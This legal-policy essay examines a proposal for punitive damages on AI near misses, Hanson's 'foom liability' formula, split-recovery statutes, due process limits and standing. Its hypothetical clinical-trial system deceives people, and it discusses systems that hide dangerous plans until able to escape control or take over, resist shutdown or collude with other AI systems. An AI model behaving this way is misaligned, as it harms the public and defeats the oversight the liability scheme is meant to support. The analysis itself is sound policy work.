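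In the clinical trial with a 10 percent chance of a near miss, there are 50 near misses per catastrophe, and the company must be able to pay $20 billion, twice the insurance limit Weil mentioned. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) treats about $20 billion as a loss that insurers could feasibly cover in full or for the most part. Even on that view, if the chance of a near miss were 5 percent, the award would rise to $40 billion, more than insurers could cover.

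The limit is tighter still for human extinction. Weil's post gives the example of a system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing it. US regulators value a statistical life at roughly $10 million, as AXRP's host Daniel Filan noted in the interview. At that value, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, before counting any future generations. A millionth of that is $80 billion. Tort awards tend to use lower values for a life, but this risk alone could still produce an award several times larger than any insurer would cover, even if a near miss were certain. The proposal therefore works best for risks that are very small and likely to give a warning.

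### A checklist or a tax instead

The economist Robin Hanson had already proposed punitive damages for AI near misses, but he wanted a policy that did not depend on anybody's estimate of the risk. His concern was "foom", a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very rapidly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. In Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability*, he suggested strict liability with total damages of

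*D = (M + H) × F^k*

*H* is here the harm the victims actually suffered, and *M* and *F* are numbers that the legislature would choose, with *M* above zero and *F* above one. The exponent *k* (Hanson writes *N*) is how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it was acting as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
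- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole property from others

Suppose the legislature sets *M* at $6 million and *F* at 5. The clinical trial did $10 million of harm, and the system was an agent that practiced deception. If the jury also finds that the company monitored it negligently, three conditions apply and the damages are ($10 million + $6 million) × 5³, or $2 billion. If the jury finds the monitoring adequate, two conditions apply and the damages are $400 million. If it finds both that the monitoring was negligent and that the system could do a wide range of tasks, four conditions apply and the damages are $10 billion.

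Hanson's formula spares the jury from estimating the probability of a catastrophe, but it relies heavily on these yes-or-no findings. In the AXRP interview, Weil objected that many of the conditions are matters of degree and that there is no good reason to weight them equally. He would rather have a rough estimate of the risk itself than a precise count of things loosely correlated with it. But he said a legislature could write a formula into a statute if someone found one that was good enough and easier for juries to apply. The formulas also differ in how they treat the number of victims. If the trial had injured ten people, Hanson's damages with three conditions would have fallen from $2 billion to $875 million, although the system was no less dangerous.

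Hanson, like Weil, came to favor separating the defendant's payment from the plaintiff's award. In a note added in June 2024, he wrote that the victims should get "not much more than D" and that the rest should go to "a much more diffuse recipient". Since *D* is the whole payment, he presumably meant *H*, the harm they suffered.

A tax on the expected harm from risky models would avoid the problem of rare near misses. The developer in the clinical-trial case would pay $2 billion when it deployed the system, and no jury would have to award $20 billion. The tax would also cover catastrophes that give no warning.

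Weil once advocated a carbon tax, but he explains in the interview why he does not think the same approach would work for AI. Every ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage, so a government can measure emissions and charge for each ton. AI risk has no comparable unit. Two models of the same size may differ greatly in danger, depending on how much each developer spent on safety, so a tax on size would have the same weakness as a flat levy. The US government made a similar mistake with its nuclear indemnity program. Trout (2024) notes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the government based the program's fees on each plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not reduce its fee by running the plant more safely.

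The tax and the lawsuit both require someone to estimate *N*. An agency setting a tax would have to do so in advance for every model, including the many that never injure anyone, while a court would do so only for models that had failed, and would know how they failed. Weil adds that an agency able to assess each model's risk perfectly could just decide whether to allow its deployment, though he grants that a tax might still help if the model's benefits were uncertain. The lawsuit is preferable where near misses are common and informative. Where they are rare, even a crude tax may deter more than an award that nobody expects to pay. Trout proposes mandatory government insurance with fees that would work much like a tax.

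### Can a jury estimate the risk?

The award under Weil's formula is proportional to *N*, and experts' estimates of *N* differ by far more than a factor of ten. If the jury in the clinical-trial case put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02 percent, the award would be $200 million. At 2 percent, it would be $20 billion.

Weil suggests basing the estimate on tests of the model. For each way the model could cause a catastrophe, evaluators would estimate the probability that it is able to and the probability that it would if it could. Multiplying both probabilities by the harm, then adding the results for every way considered, gives a lower bound for *N*, because the evaluators will have missed some. They could also look for warning signs such as deception, resistance to being shut down or a tendency to collude with other AI systems.

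*N* must be what a reasonable person would have expected when the company trained or deployed the system, given what the company knew or should have known. The later accident should not change *N*, which limits how much the jury can learn from the failure. But Weil's argument that a jury is better placed than a regulator depends on the failure being informative. He reconciles the two claims by saying that the way a system failed may show what its developer should have known. Jurors may find it hard to use the failure only for that purpose after hearing from 100 injured people.

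Trout expects courts' estimates to be ad hoc, to vary widely and to leave out much of the available information. Weil replies that any policy for reducing AI risk depends, at least implicitly, on an estimate of the risk. A regulator who writes safety rules must make that estimate earlier and must also know which precautions work. Weil also argues that juries need not be accurate in each case, because developers respond to what they expect to pay, and errors in both directions will cancel out unless juries are biased.

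The second reply fails when awards approach what the company can pay. Suppose the correct award is $2 billion and juries are equally likely to award nothing or $4 billion. The average award is correct, but a company worth $3 billion will pay either nothing or $3 billion, so it expects to pay only $1.5 billion. Bankruptcy limits errors against the company but not errors in its favor. Since rare near misses require very large awards, this bias would be worst in those cases, where the formula already works least well.

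Trout also doubts that such a noisy signal would make developers more careful, since they may find good lawyers a more reliable investment than safety measures. The formula's dependence on *N* makes this plausible. In the clinical-trial case, a lawyer who persuades the jury that the chance of catastrophe was 0.1 percent instead of 0.2 percent saves the company $1 billion, as much as a safety measure that actually halved the risk. The company has to pay for the safety measure before deployment, but it needs the lawyer only if a near miss occurs. Weil's proposal is more persuasive if independent evaluators measure the risk before anyone has a stake in a lawsuit.

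### Suppressed warnings and missing ones

A developer can reduce its expected payment by making either the catastrophe or the near miss less likely, but only the first makes the world much safer. Suppose the drug company could pay $50 million for a filter that catches half of all small deceptions before anyone is hurt, but does nothing to stop a system that waits for a chance to do something far worse. The filter cuts the chance of a near miss from 10 to 5 percent, which prevents $500,000 of expected injury. If *CT* means actual harm, the company's expected punitive damages fall from $200 million to $100 million, so it buys the filter, which hides signs of the danger without making the catastrophe less likely.

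If *CT* means expected harm, the filter saves the company almost nothing. When the near miss becomes half as likely, the award doubles to $40 billion, so the expected payment stays at $2 billion. Weil claims this as an advantage of the formula, saying that measures which reduce compensable harm without reducing *N* would not reduce expected punitive damages unless they eliminated compensable harm completely. But the claim also requires that the company can pay the full award. If it has at most $20 billion, halving the chance of a near miss halves its expected payment to $1 billion, which makes the filter worthwhile for the company again.

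Weil told AXRP that he worries about companies removing the small incidents without solving the larger problem. He would put more of the punitive damages on injuries whose prevention would also reduce the catastrophic risk, and the elasticities are meant to do this. But as the dosing example shows, they only divide the total among plaintiffs. If every injury had an elasticity of 0.1, *EP/EA* would still be 1 for everyone and the award would still be *N*. The company would then pay in full for a risk that preventing those injuries would barely reduce.

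Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of liability also discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks, which society currently relies on them to discover. Weil's proposal could make this worse, because the tests that reveal a danger are also the plaintiffs' best evidence of *N*. Counting what the company *should* have known helps only if a court can tell which tests a careful company would have run. Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or neutral experts should have the power to ensure that developers investigate properly, which would also supply the evidence that Weil's juries need.

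Some catastrophes may give no warning. In the interview, Filan raised the worry with Weil that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it. The system in the clinical trial gave itself away over a small goal. Weil counts the trial as a near miss because a system that understood its situation better might have behaved perfectly until it could do much more harm. This possibility also suggests that the most dangerous systems would produce the fewest lawsuits. Trout similarly doubts that courts will easily find harms correlated with uninsurable risks.

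Hanson is optimistic because his scenario requires so many things to go wrong together that there should be many similar cases in which only some of them do. A system might try to hide its plans and fail, or escape control without being capable enough to do much damage. Weil also mentions failed takeover attempts and systems that don't avoid being caught once they have achieved their goals. He adds that even if one system would never produce a near miss, a slightly different one might, and a developer can't be sure in advance which it has built. He also points out that the law depends on developers *expecting* near misses with high probability, not on thousands of them happening.

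The disagreement is about how often such incidents would precede a catastrophe. The whole scheme depends on that frequency, and nobody has measured it. Weil sees no strong reason to think that near misses will be too rare, but he accepts that the law will need something else if they are. In *Your AI Breaks It?* he mentions requiring approval before deployment, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for drugs.

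### Who could adopt the rule

Finally, Trout objects that the proposal is unprecedented. It would change punitive damages throughout tort law and might violate the Constitution's guarantee of due process. Weil largely agrees that this is a difficulty. Courts normally require malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could seldom prove against an AI developer, and he would drop that requirement even in strict liability cases. He argues that punitive damages should make up for whatever deterrence compensatory damages fail to provide, and that compensatory damages can fall short when nobody was reckless.

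Economists have made that argument for decades without persuading the courts. Polinsky and Shavell proposed that punitive damages should make up for the chance that a wrongdoer escapes liability. Weil told AXRP that because judges did not adopt their proposal, nobody should count on judges adopting his. He considers legislation more likely to succeed. A state legislature can abolish the malice requirement, and unlike a court, it can announce the new rule before the first accident. Developers need to know the rule in advance for it to influence how they train and deploy their systems. Weil thinks this notice might also answer some of the due process concerns.

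## Sending part of an award to a fund within constitutional limits

A legislature that adopted Weil's proposal and wanted a safety fund to receive part of each award could model its law on existing split-recovery statutes. *Punitive Damages as Societal Damages* (Sharkey 2003) counted twelve states that had introduced such statutes since the mid-1980s, eight of which still had one. Courts have generally let states take their share of the money. They have been much stricter about how much a jury may make a defendant pay, and sending part of the payment to a fund does not relax that limit.

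### How the statutes work

The table gives the terms that Sharkey recorded in 2003, except for Utah's, which come from the current Utah Code. Justia's *Civil Damages and Apportionment of Fault* (2025) shows that Alaska's code still has its section on punitive damages.

| State | Share taken | Recipient | Do legal fees come out first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 50% | General fund | Yes |
| Georgia | 75%, in product liability cases only | State treasury | Yes |
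| Illinois | Judge decides | Department of Human Services | Judge decides |
| Indiana | 75% | Violent crime victims' fund | No |
| Iowa | At least 75%, unless the conduct was aimed specifically at the plaintiff | Civil Reparations Trust Fund | Yes |
| Missouri | 50% | Tort Victims' Compensation Fund | Yes |
| Oregon | 60% | Criminal Injuries Compensation Account | No |
| Utah | 50% of the amount above $50,000 | General fund | Each side bears its share |

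A defendant cannot avoid these laws by moving a case to federal court. A federal appeals opinion published by Leagle confirms that Oregon's 60 percent share applies to any case a federal court decides under Oregon law.

Whether the lawyer's fee comes out before or after the state's share can matter as much as the size of that share. Suppose a jury awards $900,000 in punitive damages, the state takes 75 percent and the plaintiff's lawyer charges a third. If the fee comes out first, the lawyer gets $300,000, the state $450,000 and the plaintiff $150,000. If the state takes its share first and the lawyer can charge a third only of what remains, the state gets $675,000, the lawyer $75,000 and the plaintiff still $150,000. The lawyer bears the whole difference, which matters because the lawyer usually decides how much work goes into the claim.

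If the lawyer could still charge a third of the full $900,000 award, the $300,000 fee would exceed the plaintiff's $225,000 share, and the plaintiff would lose money by winning punitive damages. According to Sharkey, Indiana's statute leaves open whether a lawyer may charge for the state's share. Oregon's statute limits the lawyer's fee to 20 percent of the punitive award.

Utah divides the fees for obtaining an award between the plaintiff and the state in proportion to what each receives. On an award of $250,000, the plaintiff receives the first $50,000 and half of the rest, or $150,000 in all, and the state receives $100,000. If the fees are $75,000, the plaintiff owes $45,000 and the state owes $30,000. The state owes its share only out of money it collects.

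For an ordinary claim, taking the lawyer's fee out before the state takes its share protects the lawyer's incentive to prepare the case. This protection matters less in Weil's clinical-trial example, where the lawyers would earn about $167 million even if the state took its 75 percent first. Taking the fee out first would raise their earnings to about $667 million and cut the fund's share from $1.5 billion to $1 billion.

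Some of these laws have raised very little. Illinois's department received $2,000 in 1990 and $23,000 in 1995, and nothing else between 1987 and Sharkey's inquiry in 2003. That year, a judge gave the state an entire $3 billion punitive award against Philip Morris, but the Illinois Supreme Court threw out the judgment in 2005. Sharkey found that Illinois lawyers and judges hardly knew the law existed, and that nobody monitored awards. In Iowa, the fund sometimes learned of an award from a newspaper or television. Missouri auditors found that the state had no procedure to make court clerks report punitive judgments and did not check the fees lawyers deducted.

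Most of the legislatures acted when many people blamed punitive damages for the rising cost of liability insurance, and they expected plaintiffs who kept less to bring fewer claims. They also wanted to end windfalls. Some wanted revenue, but for most, building up a fund was not the main goal. Fewer claims mean less deterrence, unless the legislature raises the defendant's payment as Polinsky and Che recommend.

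### Paying for harm to people outside the lawsuit

Sharkey offers a better reason for diverting the money. Juries often set punitive damages with everyone the defendant hurt in mind, but a single plaintiff collects the whole award. Sharkey would treat the part based on harm to people outside the lawsuit as "societal damages", a form of compensation for those people. The jury would award one amount for the plaintiff's loss and another for the other victims' losses, and the second amount would go to a fund for those victims. Any amount meant purely as punishment would be a third category.

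Her main example is Debra Ciraolo, whom New York City jail employees strip-searched under an unconstitutional city policy. A jury awarded her $19,645 in compensatory damages and $5 million in punitive damages. City records showed that the policy had affected about 65,000 people. If each suffered as much as Ciraolo, the total harm was nearly $1.3 billion, so $5 million was far too little to deter the city, even though it was far more than one person should receive. An appeals court overturned the punitive award because cities are immune from punitive damages.

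The city later agreed to pay $50 million to settle claims over about 50,000 such searches, or roughly $1,000 each. Either the settlement badly underpaid the other victims or Ciraolo's award was a poor guide to their losses. A jury awarding societal damages would therefore need evidence of how many absent victims there were and how much they lost.

Iowa's statute comes closest to the theory. The jury decides whether the defendant's conduct was directed specifically at the plaintiff. The plaintiff keeps all the punitive damages if it was, but at most a quarter if other people could also have been victims. In *Wilson v. IBP*, a nurse at a meat-packing company told a doctor that an injured worker was faking. The evidence showed that the company treated other injured workers the same way. The jury awarded $4,000 in compensatory damages and $15 million in punitive damages, which the Iowa Supreme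 Court reduced to $2 million. Wilson received $500,000, and the other $1.5 million, less legal fees, went to the Civil Reparations Trust Fund.

That fund pays for legal help for poor people and for insurance assistance, so Wilson's coworkers had no claim on it. Under Sharkey's approach, the jury would have valued the coworkers' injuries, and the money would have gone into a fund for them. A coworker could claim from the fund or sue separately, and the company would get credit for what it had already paid. If nobody could identify the other victims, the money could go to something related to the wrong, such as workplace training.

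An AI system with millions of users almost always has other potential victims, so Iowa's test would send most of the award to the fund. The theory of societal damages works well for an escaped computer worm that costs each of a million owners too little to justify a lawsuit, but it does not fit a near miss, because the people the developer endangered have lost nothing that a fund could repay. The fund could only spend the money on making a future catastrophe less likely, so the reason for the charge would be deterrence rather than compensation.

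In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) argue against a single liability rule for AI. They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or a legislative scheme, depending on the use and the type of harm. They also expect the availability of insurance to affect how much liability is reasonable. One such legislative scheme could be a fund for widespread small losses, while people with serious injuries could still bring ordinary lawsuits.

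### The court that created its own fund

Ohio had no split-recovery statute when its Supreme Court decided *Dardinger v. Anthem Blue Cross & Blue Shield* in 2002. An insurer had stopped paying for a woman's cancer treatment, and she died. Her husband sued, and a jury awarded $2.5 million in compensatory damages and $49 million in punitive damages. The court voted four to three to reduce the punitive damages to $30 million. To accept that amount, the husband had to agree to keep only $10 million and let the rest, after his lawyers' fees, go to a cancer research fund at Ohio State University.

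The majority reasoned that punitive damages concern the defendant's conduct toward society, so society should benefit from most of the award. It left the husband a third because plaintiffs need a reason to bring such cases. It chose a recipient connected to the wrong, since the insurer's other customers included people who might one day need cancer treatment.

The law professor Richard Epstein called the decision "grotesque" and regarded it as a taking of the husband's property. Sharkey thinks the takings claim is weaker than it looks, because plaintiffs have no right to punitive damages. Still, the husband could not have known before he sued that the court would give most of the money away. A plaintiff deciding whether to spend heavily on a near-miss case would want to know the division in advance, which requires a statute or a settled rule.

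### Takings

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation, and the rule also binds the states. Whether a split-recovery statute violates this rule depends largely on when the award becomes the plaintiff's property.

Colorado's statute sent a third of punitive damages to the state's general fund. It also declared that the fund had no interest in the claim or the lawsuit until payment came due. In *Kirk v. Denver Publishing Co.* (1991), the Colorado Supreme Court held that the judgment already belonged to the plaintiff by then, so the state was taking the plaintiff's property. The court's second ground was that the law made a few successful plaintiffs bear a disproportionate share of the cost of running the state, which taxpayers as a whole should bear.

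No other state supreme court had struck down such a law as a taking when Sharkey wrote. Courts in Alaska, Florida, Georgia, Indiana, Iowa and Oregon had rejected the argument, reasoning that a plaintiff has no property right in punitive damages before judgment. According to Public.Law's *Distribution of punitive damages*, the Oregon Supreme Court held in *DeMendoza v. Huffman* (2002) that the state's share also did not violate the Oregon constitution's guarantees of a jury trial and of a remedy for injury, because the plaintiff has no inherent right to the award. Alaska's judges had split two to two in 2002, which left the statute standing. In *Reust v. Alaska Petroleum Contractors Inc*, the Alaska Supreme Court later rejected another challenge and approved the trial judge's decision to let the state join the case.

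Courts can also object on state-law grounds unrelated to property. According to Horvitz & Levy's *Indiana trial judge refuses to apply cap on punitive damages* (2012), a jury awarded $150,000 in punitive damages to a man who accused his uncle, a priest, of molesting him. The judge ruled that the state's $50,000 cap violated the separation of powers and refused to reduce the award. The judge also refused to give the state its 75 percent share. If both rules had been applied, the man would have kept $12,500 before legal fees. The Indiana Supreme Court upheld the cap the next year in *State v. Doe* (Faegre Drinker, *Damages Caps in Product Liability Cases*).

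A statute can avoid the problem in *Kirk* if it gives the fund its interest when the jury returns its verdict, before the plaintiff owns a judgment, and does not apply to existing judgments. Sending the money to a fund with a defined purpose, instead of the general treasury, also helps answer the Colorado court's second objection.

### Due process and the 200-to-1 award

The takings cases protect the plaintiff's part of the award, while the Due Process Clause protects the defendant by limiting the size of the whole award. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the US Supreme Court told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the punitive damages compare with the harm, and what civil penalties the law allows for similar conduct.

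In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer had refused in bad faith to settle a claim against two of its customers, and their lawyer asked a Utah jury to punish the company for its practices across the country. The Utah courts awarded the customers $1 million in compensatory damages and $145 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court found the punitive award excessive. It set no fixed limit but said that few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would satisfy due process, and that the limit might be 1 to 1 when compensatory damages are substantial. The Court left room for higher ratios when very bad conduct causes only a small economic loss or when the injury is hard to detect.

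Weil's clinical-trial example combines $10 million in compensatory damages with $2 billion in punitive damages, a ratio of 200 to 1. A cap of 9 to 1 would limit the punitive award to $90 million, or 4.5 percent of the expected harm it is meant to charge for, and a cap of 1 to 1 would limit it to $10 million. A court might well choose the lower cap because the compensatory damages are substantial.

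Juries have occasionally awarded billions of dollars in punitive damages, but two awards from 2026 were far smaller. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a California jury had awarded a 20-year-old woman at least $3 million from Meta and YouTube for harm from childhood addiction to social media, and had recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. The following month, the highest court in Massachusetts upheld a $56 million punitive award against Philip Morris. In *Fontaine v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby that opposed the award, had called it the largest in the state's history. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, a jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages, but in 2008 the Supreme Court allowed only $507.5 million, equal to the compensatory damages. That decision rested on maritime law, not the Constitution, but it shows how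 the Court viewed a high ratio of punitive to compensatory damages in a disaster that had actually happened.

Weil, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, acknowledges that courts are reluctant to allow high ratios of punitive to compensatory damages but says that some precedents support them. His best precedent is probably *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages on top of $19,000 in compensatory damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its intended victim millions. Sharkey notes that the Court also mentioned the possible harm to other victims. If the ratio can account for harm that a defendant risked but did not cause, a near miss might justify a large award.

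In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the widow of an Oregon smoker had won $821,000 in compensatory damages and $79.5 million in punitive damages, a ratio of about 97 to 1. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people who are not parties to the case, because the defendant has no opportunity to answer their claims, for example by showing that a particular smoker knew the risk. The jury may still consider the danger to others when it judges how reprehensible the conduct was. The Court also said that the potential harm it had counted in earlier cases was potential harm to the plaintiff.

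On that reading, the catastrophe adds almost nothing to the harm side of the ratio. If $1 trillion of harm had fallen evenly on the world's 8 billion people, each would have lost $125, and the 100 plaintiffs together would have lost $12,500. People outside the lawsuit would have borne the rest.

Weil could reply that his award charges the developer for a risk it created and does not punish it for past injuries to outsiders, because there were none. *Williams* concerned injuries that smokers had already suffered, so a court could treat a pure risk differently. But the reasoning in *Williams* applies to both, because the amount would still be based almost entirely on the interests of people who are not in court, and the Court regards punitive damages as punishment even when a state's aim is deterrence. The 97-to-1 award eventually survived because the Oregon Supreme Court upheld it again on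 a state-law ground and the US Supreme Court dropped its review in 2009. A high ratio therefore does not always invalidate an award, but a developer's lawyers would have a strong argument against 200 to 1.

*State Farm* also limits where the harm that a state punishes can occur. Sharkey reads the decision as allowing a jury to consider harm to people within the state but not across the country. If the expected harm in the clinical-trial case were spread evenly over the world's population, a state with 8 million people could count only a thousandth of it, or $2 million.

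Sending most of a punitive award to a fund would not help it meet the limits on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages or on punishing out-of-state conduct, since the defendant pays the same amount whoever receives it. Utah and Oregon both had split-recovery statutes when the Court decided *State Farm* and *Williams*, and the Court did not apply a more lenient test in either case because of them.

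Calling the payment societal damages might not satisfy *Williams* either. Sharkey proposed her version before the Court decided that case. A defendant who cannot contest the claims of absent people can raise the same objection whether the payment is meant to compensate them or to punish the defendant. Sharkey suggests making the other victims a class after the verdict, with the right to opt out and sue separately. That would come closer to satisfying the Court, because the victims would be part of the case and the defendant could contest who belongs in the class. It would not work for a near miss, which leaves no comparable group of injured people.

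The fund raises another due process question. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the Supreme Court objected to a village mayor judging liquor cases when the fines helped fund his village. Jurors who know that a punitive award will go to the state might similarly see a large award as a way to reduce their taxes. Courts that have considered the matter have generally not allowed juries to hear about the state's share, for fear of inflated awards.

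The limited evidence does not support that fear. In an experiment by Michelle Anderson and Robert MacCoun (1999), students acting as jurors in a personal injury case were more likely to award punitive damages when the plaintiff would receive them than when a state fund would. Among those who made an award, the amounts were about the same. Sharkey's proposal requires jurors to know about the fund, because they have to value the losses of the people it will pay. For a near-miss fund, the experiment suggests instead that jurors might refuse punitive damages altogether if most of the money would go to an agency rather than the people they saw in court.

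### When the state's share may be a fine

The Eighth Amendment prohibits excessive fines. In *Browning-Ferris v. Kelco Disposal* (1989), a waste company in Vermont argued that $6 million in punitive damages, on top of about $51,000 in compensatory damages, violated this prohibition. The Supreme Court held that the prohibition does not apply to damages in a private lawsuit when the government neither brought the case nor has a right to part of the award. All the money was going to a private competitor, so the company lost.

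That holding depended on the state neither bringing the case nor having a right to part of the award. A split-recovery statute removes the second condition. The Court expressly left open whether the prohibition on excessive fines applies when a government recovers punitive damages in a civil case. It did not settle the question in *Cooper Industries v. Leatherman* (2001), where Oregon was due to receive 60 percent of the award. It has since confirmed, in *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), that the prohibition binds the states.

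Lower courts have disagreed about split-recovery statutes. A federal judge struck down Georgia's in 1990, partly for imposing excessive fines, but the Georgia Supreme Court upheld it in 1993. Sharkey criticizes the federal decision, arguing that even if the state's share is a fine, a court should decide whether a particular fine is too large rather than abolish the whole system. Rabe (2008), in *The Constitutionality of Split-Recovery Punitive Damage Statutes*, considers the statutes good policy but finds them constitutionally problematic because they combine a penal purpose with a direct financial benefit to the state. She argues that legislatures could redesign the statutes to avoid this problem.

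One way to stay within constitutional limits is to keep the money out of the state treasury. The Iowa Supreme Court has relied on the fact that the state's Civil Reparations Trust Fund is separate from the treasury and can spend only on defined purposes. Another way is to limit the state's role in the lawsuit. Missouri forbids the state to intervene, but this also makes it easier for the state to miss money it is owed. In Iowa, by contrast, the attorney general's staff appear in cases to protect the fund's share.

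Sharkey would go further and make the payment compensatory, because a payment that only repairs harm is not a fine. But in *Austin v. United States* (1993), the Supreme Court treated a payment as punishment if it served partly to punish or deter. A near-miss award exists to deter, so a court could treat the fund's share as a fine even if every dollar went to safety research.

The award might still survive review under the Excessive Fines Clause. Under *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), a fine is excessive if it is grossly disproportionate to the gravity of the offense. Because the test compares the fine with the offense rather than with the plaintiff's compensatory damages, a judge could consider how many people the developer had endangered. But this test would apply in addition to the due process limits.

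### What a statute can change

State legislatures created some of the obstacles and can remove them. They can drop the requirement of malice for near misses, as Weil proposes, and they can make an exception to their own caps. In Sharkey's account, Alaska and Indiana both limited punitive damages in large cases to three times the compensatory damages. In the clinical-trial example, such a cap would reduce the $2 billion to $30 million before the constitutional question arose. A statute can also require courts to notify the fund of every punitive verdict, which would address the failures in Iowa, Illinois and Missouri. (Settlements that avoid the state's share are a separate problem.)

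Congress, unlike a state, could pass a statute that takes account of harm across the whole country, so the territorial limit in *State Farm* would matter much less. But the Fifth Amendment imposes its own due process limit on the federal government, and neither Congress nor a state can authorize a jury to ignore the Supreme Court's limits on punitive damages. A legislature that wants to collect about $2 billion after a $10 million injury would do better to use a payment other than punitive damages.

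A civil penalty is the obvious candidate, because its amount can depend on the offense instead of the injury. In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million under the state's consumer protection law. Fortune reported that the jury applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 to each violation, which implies 75,000 violations. The state did not have to show that compensatory damages equaled any particular fraction of the total. A legislature could similarly set a penalty for deploying an AI system without required safety tests, and make it larger for more dangerous systems. The penalty would be directly subject to the Excessive Fines Clause, but not to any limit on the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages.

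Even if courts still used punitive damages, a large penalty set by law would support a larger award, because one of the tests in *BMW v. Gore* compares the award with the penalties available for similar conduct. It would also give developers notice of what a violation might cost. But officials often settle for much less than the law allows. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, Exxon faced criminal fines of up to $5.1 billion. It paid $25 million, plus $100 million in restitution.

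## Deciding who may bring the claim

A fund receives nothing from a wrongdoer until someone demands the money. In an ordinary lawsuit, the victim sues because they keep the award. When a statute sends most of the payment to a fund, the victim has less reason to sue, and a plaintiff who would receive none of it may have no right to sue in a US federal court. The statute's drafter then has to find another claimant, such as a private person working for a share of the recovery, an attorney general, or an agency with the power to bill the defendant.

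### Injury, causation and redress

The US Constitution lets federal courts decide only "cases" and "controversies". Courts take this to mean that a plaintiff must have a personal stake in a claim to have standing, the right to bring it. Justice Brett Kavanaugh restated the test in the Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). The plaintiff must have a concrete injury that affects her personally and has happened or is about to happen. The defendant must be the likely cause of the injury, and the court must be able to order something that would probably redress it, such as compensation or an end to the harm.

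Congress cannot waive these requirements. Kavanaugh gave the example of a factory in Maine that breaks a federal environmental law. A neighbor whose land it pollutes can sue, but a resident of Hawaii cannot, even if a federal statute offers damages to both.

When the money goes to a fund, redress is usually the hardest part of standing to show. In *Steel Co. v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), an environmental group sued a small Chicago manufacturer that had failed for years to report the hazardous chemicals it stored. The company filed the overdue reports after the group warned it but before the group sued. The statute allowed penalties of up to $25,000 a day for each violation, payable to the US Treasury. The Supreme Court held that the group had no standing. The penalties might have counted as redress if they had gone to the group, but its only interest was in seeing the law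 enforced, which it shared with everyone else. The prospect of recovering its legal costs did not give it standing either, because then anyone could gain standing just by suing.

Two years later, the Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Friends of the Earth, Inc. v. Laidlaw Environmental Services (TOC), Inc.* (2000), although the penalty, which the trial judge had set at $405,800, again went to the Treasury. Laidlaw ran a waste plant in South Carolina that repeatedly discharged more mercury into a river than its permit allowed. Kenneth Lee Curtis, who lived half a mile away, testified that he would like to fish there as he had as a teenager, but feared the pollution. Laidlaw was still violating its permit when the environmental groups sued, so a penalty would give it a reason to stop, which would help people like Curtis.

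Justice Antonin Scalia objected in dissent that a polluter responds to the penalties it might face, whether or not a court imposes them in a given case. The majority replied that a threat deters only if people expect someone to carry it out, and that a company will be more careful once it has paid a penalty. But the majority accepted that the deterrent effect would sometimes be too small or remote to support standing.

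The timing of the suit therefore matters. A company that stops breaking the law before anyone sues is in the same position as the Chicago manufacturer. If it stops afterward, it can have the case dismissed only by making it "absolutely clear" that the violations will not recur. Both environmental statutes required private plaintiffs to give 60 days' notice before suing. If a law on AI near misses had a similar notice period, a developer could withdraw the dangerous system within those 60 days and avoid any private suit seeking a payment that would go wholly to a fund.

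### Plaintiffs who keep all, some or none of the money

The table applies these rules to the clinical-trial example, in which an AI system injures 100 participants and exposes everyone else to a small risk of catastrophe.

| Who sues | What the suit seeks | Standing in federal court |
|---|---|---|
| Injured participant | Punitive damages that she keeps | Yes |
| Injured participant | Punitive damages of which a fund takes 75% | Yes |
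| Injured participant | A payment entirely to the fund, after the conduct has stopped | Probably not |
| Injured participant | A payment entirely to the fund, while the conduct continues and threatens her | Yes, if the payment is likely to deter it |
| Person endangered but unhurt | Damages for having been at risk | No |
| Person whom a system still in use endangers | An order to stop using it | Yes, if the danger is imminent and substantial |

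A plaintiff who keeps a quarter of the punitive damages still gets something for her injury, and even a very small amount can be enough for standing. In *Uzuegbunam v. Preczewski* (2021), the Supreme Court held that nominal damages, such as a single dollar, can redress a past injury. A split-recovery statute is therefore likely to leave a plaintiff too little to make suing worthwhile long before it leaves her too little for standing.

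A statute that gave the fund *all* the punitive damages would be riskier, even if participants kept their compensatory damages. A plaintiff must show standing separately for each form of relief, so a defendant could argue that she lacks standing to seek punitive damages because they would do nothing for her. Leaving her a modest share would avoid this argument at little cost to the fund.

The people whom the trial endangered but did not injure are in a much weaker position. TransUnion, a credit reporting agency, had placed alerts in people's files saying that their names might match names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. It compared only names, so it flagged thousands of innocent people. A class of 8,185 sued. During the period at issue, TransUnion had sent misleading reports about 1,853 of them to other businesses, while the alerts about the other 6,332 stayed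 in its own files. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that only the 1,853 could claim damages over the company's careless checking.

Kavanaugh compared the rest of the class to a woman who drives home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver. She can sue for damages if he crashes into her, but not if she gets home safely, even though the risk was real. She might have been able to seek an order preventing the harm while it was still imminent. The Court left open whether the distress of knowing about a danger could itself be an injury.

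The ruling shows how much deterrence can depend on standing. An appeals court had approved awards of about $4,900 for each of 8,185 people, or roughly $40 million in total. At the same rate, the 1,853 people with standing would receive about $9 million. TransUnion would therefore pay less than a quarter as much, although it had been equally careless about all 8,185.

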